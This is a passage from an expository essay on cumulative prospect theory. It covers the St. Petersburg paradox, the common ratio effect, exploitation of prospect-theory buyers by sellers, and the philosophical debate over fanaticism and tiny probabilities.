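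Sejdiu and Dierkes found a similar conflict with the common ratio effect, one of the best-known patterns in risky choice. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When both chances were divided by four, giving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the larger prize. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami use these results to show why expected utility fails, since dividing both chances by four divides both expected utilities by four and cannot change their order.

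Sejdiu and Dierkes use pairs with equal averages, such as a chance p of $3,000 against a chance p/2 of $6,000. People tend to choose the $3,000 when p is 90% and the $6,000 when p is 0.2%. If z is the larger prize, CPT predicts the riskier choice when

w(p/2)/w(p) > v(z/2)/v(z).

For the St. Petersburg lottery to have a finite value, the ratio of weights near p = 0 must be no greater than the ratio of values at very large prizes, but the common ratio effect at large stakes requires it to be no smaller. Sejdiu and Dierkes conclude that no continuous, increasing value function v and weighting function w can explain both a finite price and the common ratio effect at all large stakes.

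A direct argument shows why. Suppose that below some fixed chance, a person always prefers to halve the chance and double the prize. In the St. Petersburg lottery each extra toss does exactly that, so the product v(2^n) · w(2^(1−n)) never shrinks. If doubling a prize always adds at least some fixed percentage to its value, as it does under a power function, then every toss adds at least a fixed amount to the regrouped sum, and the total is infinite. (This also covers the case in which the two limiting ratios are equal, where the published proof is too quick.)

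This argument doesn't apply to logarithmic or bounded value functions, because doubling an already huge prize adds almost nothing to its value. But with these functions, the common ratio effect disappears at large stakes. With v(x) = ln(1 + x) and Prelec's weights at θ = 0.53, the St. Petersburg lottery has a finite value, but Sejdiu calculates that for a $6,000 prize, people would switch to the riskier gamble only at chances below about 7 in 100 billion. With De Giorgi and Hens's function and the same weights, people would choose the riskier gamble at p = 0.2% only if its prize were below about $18.

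The cubic also fails this test. Near zero, its ratio of weights is 0.5, below the 0.54 ratio of values for x^0.88, so it predicts the safer choice at very small probabilities. The two sets of estimates in the table with α below γ predict the safer choice at every probability. The 1992 estimates produce a switch at about 91%, so they narrowly fail to predict the usual choice at 90%.

The theorem depends on what people would do at probabilities far smaller than any in these experiments. A weighting function could follow the 1992 curve down to a probability of 1 in 1,024 and then run in a straight line to zero. It would make the same predictions as the 1992 function for all the choices just described, but give the St. Petersburg lottery a finite value. The predicted price would still be about $160, so this function does not describe behaviour well either.

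### A jump at zero

Sejdiu and Dierkes propose a discontinuous weighting function. Their simplest version is w(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, so any possible event, however unlikely, gets a weight of at least 0.1. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 drawing of the weighting function similarly had apparent jumps at both ends. Some field evidence also supports the idea. Barseghyan and colleagues studied the insurance deductibles chosen by more than 4,000 households, and their fitted weight approaches about 6% as the probability approaches zero.

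With v(x) = x^0.7, the proposed function predicts the common ratio effect, with the switch at a chance of about 42%. It also appears to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. The 0.1 cancels when one weight is subtracted from another, so the prize 2^n gets a weight of 0.8 · 2^-n and the sum converges. Sejdiu and Dierkes calculate a price of $5.89. (They take w(1) as 0.9 in this sum. With w(1) = 1 the price is $6.29.)

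The solution fails if the game is capped. If the largest prize is 2^30 dollars, there is no larger prize whose weight could cancel the 0.1. The top prize therefore gets a weight slightly above 0.1, although its chance is only one in 537 million, and the certainty equivalent of the capped game is about $40 million. Under the theory, a player would give up the unlimited game for the capped one, even though the unlimited game pays at least as much on every sequence of tosses. Cumulative weights had removed this fault.

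The price is low because the decision weights in the unlimited game add up to only 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to a top prize, which the unlimited game does not have. The regrouped sum, which respects dominance, gives every step from one prize to the next a weight of at least 0.1, so it assigns the unlimited game an infinite value. In an appendix on capped games, Sejdiu tests only continuous weighting functions and does not address this problem.

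al-Nowaihi and Dhami go the other way and argue that people often ignore very small chances. They cite work by Kunreuther and colleagues, who offered insurance against losses that became larger and rarer while the average loss stayed the same. Below a certain chance, far fewer people bought insurance, even at subsidised prices. al-Nowaihi and Dhami therefore recommend a weighting function composed of several Prelec curves, which overweights small chances but practically ignores the smallest. If θ is above 1 in the part nearest zero, the weight there falls faster than any power of p, and the St. Petersburg lottery has a finite value for every power function. But someone with such weights would not buy a ticket for a very large lottery. al-Nowaihi and Dhami point to evidence that people differ in this respect: some disregard a loss once its chance is small enough, while others pay more attention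 to its size.

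## What the result means for fanaticism: the debate to 2026

A decision rule is fanatical if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough for the rule to prefer that chance of it. The usual test is a gamble that has one prize and otherwise pays nothing. Under CPT, a chance p of a prize X has the subjective value w(p) · v(X), so a person prefers it to a sure sum s whenever

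v(X) > v(s)/w(p).

If w(p) is positive, the right-hand side is finite, so if v is unbounded, some X is large enough to satisfy the inequality. Every CPT agent with an unbounded value function and positive weights is therefore fanatical, whether or not α is below γ.

Each of these gambles has a finite value, so fanaticism is a different fault from the one Rieger and Wang found. It also arises under expected value and under expected utility with Bernoulli's logarithm. Keeping α below γ or using the cubic weighting function does not remove it. Neither does al-Nowaihi and Dhami's function, which gives the smallest chances practically no weight, but never exactly zero. Avoiding fanaticism requires either a v with a ceiling, combined with a w that rises continuously from zero, or a w that is exactly zero for all chances below some threshold.

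### The price of a long shot

If α is above γ, fanaticism also becomes cheap. To match a sure sum s, a small chance p needs a prize of about s · p^(−γ/α), so the average payoff of the gamble is about

s · p^(1−γ/α).

As p shrinks to zero, the average payoff also shrinks to zero if α is above γ, because the exponent is positive, and grows without limit if α is below γ. The table gives the average payoff a gamble needs to be as good as a sure $100.

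| Chance of winning | 1992 estimates | Wu and Gonzalez's estimates | Cubic weights (a = b = 1/2), α = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $12 | $1,270 | $117 |
| 1 in a million | $1.44 | $15,600 | $299 |
| 1 in a trillion | $0.02 | $2.4 million | $1,970 |

With the 1992 estimates, a person would give up $100 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of $21 billion, which is worth 2 cents on average. With the cubic weighting function, the prize has to be about $2 quadrillion. No one could pay that much, but in the model some prize is still large enough. Prelec's weights make long shots even more attractive than the 1992 weights do. At θ = 0.65 and α = 0.88, a prize of $1.9 million is enough at the same odds.

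### What a seller could earn

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that a firm selling gambles to such consumers can make its expected profit as large as it likes. Their conditions hold for virtually all the prospect theory functions in use. For any gamble on offer, another one makes both the firm and the consumer better off, so standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

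Akiyama, Obara and Kawase (2022), in *Optimal design of lottery with cumulative prospect theory*, model a lottery with one winning and one losing outcome. The value functions for gains and losses differ only by a constant factor, so α = β. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting functions, profit is unlimited if α is above γ or below δ, the weighting parameter for losses.

When α is above γ, the firm sells long shots. Suppose the buyer counts the ticket price as a loss. With the 1992 estimates, a one-in-a-million chance of a net gain of $1 million sells for about $27.60 and costs the firm $1 on average. If the firm multiplies both the price and the prize by a thousand, the buyer still accepts, because v has the same exponent for gains and losses. The profit also grows a thousandfold, and the firm can repeat the step indefinitely.

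When α is below δ, the firm offers the opposite bet, an almost certain small gain with a minute chance of an enormous loss. With the cubic, α = 0.88 and losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains, a person would accept $100 in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $305 billion, which is an average loss of $305. As the chance shrinks, the average loss that people will accept grows without limit, because each extra dollar lost matters less than the last.

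This creates a problem for Rieger and Wang's theorem, which requires both α < γ and β < δ. If α = β, the second inequality is the condition that makes the opposite bet profitable. In this model, any parameters that guarantee finite values for gambles with a finite average also give the firm unlimited profits. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, likewise notes that Rieger and Wang's alternative functions do not solve the profit problem.

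Hinnosaar also shows that a ban on lotteries would not protect buyers. In Hinnosaar's auction, the highest bidder wins the object and pays either nothing or a very large sum, depending on the second-highest bid. The auction brings in unlimited revenue if large losses matter less and less at the margin, for example because utility has a lower limit. So although a ceiling on the value function prevents fanaticism about gains, the corresponding floor for losses makes people easier to exploit. In practice, profits would depend mostly on how much the buyers could pay.

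Akiyama and colleagues find that the seller's profit is finite if β is above α, and they say surveys in many countries have found that it is. But their seller issues a fixed number of tickets, so the probability of winning can't be smaller than one ticket's share. If the seller can choose any probability and α is above γ, no value of β limits the profit, because at any ticket price the seller can make the probability so small that a prize big enough to attract the buyer costs almost nothing on average.

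Unlimited profit does not depend on minute chances either. In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas assume that money has constant marginal value and that a single weighting function covers gains and losses. Under these assumptions, one overweighted probability is enough. With the 1992 weight of 0.186 for a 10% chance, for example, a buyer would be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet that wins $100 with that chance and otherwise loses $22.90. The seller would earn about $10.60 on average, and this profit rises in proportion to the stakes.

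### Theories of how one ought to choose

CPT describes how people choose. Whether fanaticism is a fault is a question about what is rational or morally better, and experiments with students cannot settle it. The algebra applies to any theory that combines an unbounded scale of value with positive weights on cumulative probabilities. The estimates 0.88 and 0.61 do not generalize in this way, because they describe particular people's responses to money. It also matters less that no one could pay the prize, since the goods in the philosophical debate include very long lives and very large happy populations.

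The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a theory of rational choice with the same form as CPT for gains. She argues that an improvement in any possible outcome must count in a gamble's favour, but not necessarily in proportion to that outcome's probability. The weighting function is continuous and strictly increasing. For a cautious person it is also convex, so small chances of the best outcomes get less weight than their probability.

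With w(p) = p² and prizes of 2^n units of utility, the regrouped sum for the St. Petersburg lottery is

2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3.

If the probability of winning at least a given amount is squared and utility is linear, a St. Petersburg gamble that pays 4^n units when the first head comes on toss n has a value of 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which is infinite. Fanaticism also remains, but it requires larger prizes. To match 100 units for certain, a one-in-a-trillion chance needs a prize of 10^26 units, compared with 10^14 under expected utility.

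Caution of this kind can also bring back Rieger and Wang's problem for losses. Buchak's conditions allow w(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which is convex but infinitely steep at p = 1, so a chance q of the worst outcome gets the weight √q. Someone with these weights would give up 100 units to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 100 million units, an average loss of 0.0001. A gamble whose chance of losing more than x units is x^(−1.5) for every x above 1 has an average loss of 3 units, but its value under these weights is minus infinity.

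Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, goes further and allows weighting functions with an infinite range. With the function −1/p, the best outcome gets infinite weight, so a person would prefer any chance of $101 to a sure $100. This is more extreme than fanaticism, because the prize does not have to be enormous. With −log(1 − p), the worst outcome gets infinite weight. A person would refuse every gamble that might pay less than the sure sum, whatever the prize, and so would not be fanatical about gains. But they would also accept a sure loss of $99 to avoid any chance of losing $100.

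### Is fanaticism a fault?

Most people find fanaticism counterintuitive. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) offers a choice between a long and happy life for certain and a one-in-10^100 chance of an even better one, with instant death otherwise. Few people would gamble, however good the better life might be. This matters in practice because some arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction rely on tiny chances. Nick Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation could support 10^52 lives. On that estimate, even a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh saving billions of people now.

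Tarsney's bibliography includes Menger's 1934 article but not Rieger and Wang's paper. The link between their result and this debate is deduced from the formulas, and Tarsney does not claim it.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One consequence of rejecting it is that choices can depend on events no one can affect. If utility is a bounded function of all the value in the history of the world, how close the world already is to the upper bound depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A choice about a gamble today could therefore depend on research into ancient Egyptian lives.

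Tarsney points out that the existing arguments for fanaticism, including Wilkinson's, assume either that unaffected parts of the world can be set aside or that attitudes to risk must satisfy substantive constraints. People who believe in a bounded utility of total value already reject the first assumption, so they may accept that their choices can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. CPT values changes from a reference point, so with a bounded v it avoids fanaticism without this dependence. But in discussing voting and extinction risk, Tarsney argues that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about how much difference we make.

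Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present a trilemma in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and is offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance is below one in 10^21. Someone who prefers the last ticket to the first is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. Someone who stops along the way is timid, because they turn down ten times as many years to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to approve of every trade but not the whole series, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

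CPT is reckless with a power value function and positive weights, and timid with a bounded value function. In a severe case of timidity, CPT with De Giorgi and Hens's function ranks a sure $13 above a 99% chance of a billion dollars. Supporters of bounded utility can reply that timidity does little harm if the ceiling is far above anything at stake in ordinary choices. That is a good answer to examples like the $13, but expected utility with a high ceiling can still favour long shots. If the ceiling is a trillion times the value of a sure good, expected utility can favour giving up that good for little more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize near the ceiling.

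### Tarsney's proof

Tarsney argues that opponents of fanaticism need a broader principle than they usually defend. A voter's candidate, for example, already has some chance of winning, and one vote raises that chance slightly rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. A full anti-fanatic must therefore hold that some sure improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the two outcomes and their initial probabilities.

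This principle conflicts with three others that are hard to deny: any outcome can be made better or worse, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and preferences are not circular. To see how the proof works, suppose someone always prefers one extra year of happy life to a probability shift of one third or less. The table gives the years they would live in three equally likely states of the world.

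| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Options A and B both improve on a starting point of 0, 4 and 4 years. B adds a year in every state, while A raises only the first state, from 0 to 4, a shift of one third. The anti-fanatic therefore prefers B to A. By the same reasoning they prefer C to B and D to C. But D gives three years for certain and A gives four, so they must also prefer A to D, and their preferences form a cycle. If the person disregards only much smaller shifts, the proof uses more states and a longer chain of options.

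Bounded utility does not produce circular preferences, so it cannot satisfy the full anti-fanatical principle if the other two principles hold. Someone with bounded utility rejects long shots when the alternative is a sufficiently good sure outcome, but can favour tiny shifts of probability when a very good outcome is already likely. Suppose their utility from x units of some good is 1 − e^(−x), and they have 30 units except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of having none. They would rather remove that chance than receive an extra unit for certain, because at 30 units another one adds almost no utility. The 1992 weights strengthen the effect because they are as steep near certainty as near zero. With those weights and the same function as v, 17 units are enough for the person to prefer removing the chance, compared with 29 under expected utility.

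Ignoring small probabilities also works only in simple cases. (Tarsney says Menger himself preferred discounting small probabilities to bounding utility.) The version Tarsney considers most promising, apart from one that allows circular preferences, drops the best and worst outcomes of every gamble up to a small probability such as 0.01%. In CPT's terms, w is zero for the smallest probabilities and a straight line between the two extremes. This lets people ignore one-in-a-trillion lotteries, but if the risk of extinction is 50%, a tiny reduction in it counts as much as under expected value.

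A determined anti-fanatic can accept cyclic preferences. Tarsney describes a rule that allows them, which compares two gambles percentile by percentile and ignores advantages that cover too few percentiles. Someone who ignores shifts in probability below 10^-15 need not have any cycle with fewer than 10^15 steps, so a swindler would find it hard to take them through a full cycle. Tarsney still considers cyclic preferences a serious drawback.

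The proof does not establish that people ought to be fanatical. To derive even a weak form of fanaticism, Tarsney must assume that preferences are transitive and that they are complete, meaning that a person can rank every pair of gambles. Tarsney doubts completeness and recommends allowing gaps in preferences. In the table, a person could begin with only the preference for A over D and treat each later choice as a new preference. They could trade A for B and B for C, but would then have to refuse D, because accepting it would contradict what they already prefer. They could therefore act like an anti-fanatic for a long time without ending up worse off for certain. CPT allows no such gaps among gambles with finitely many outcomes, because it gives each one a number and so ranks every pair.
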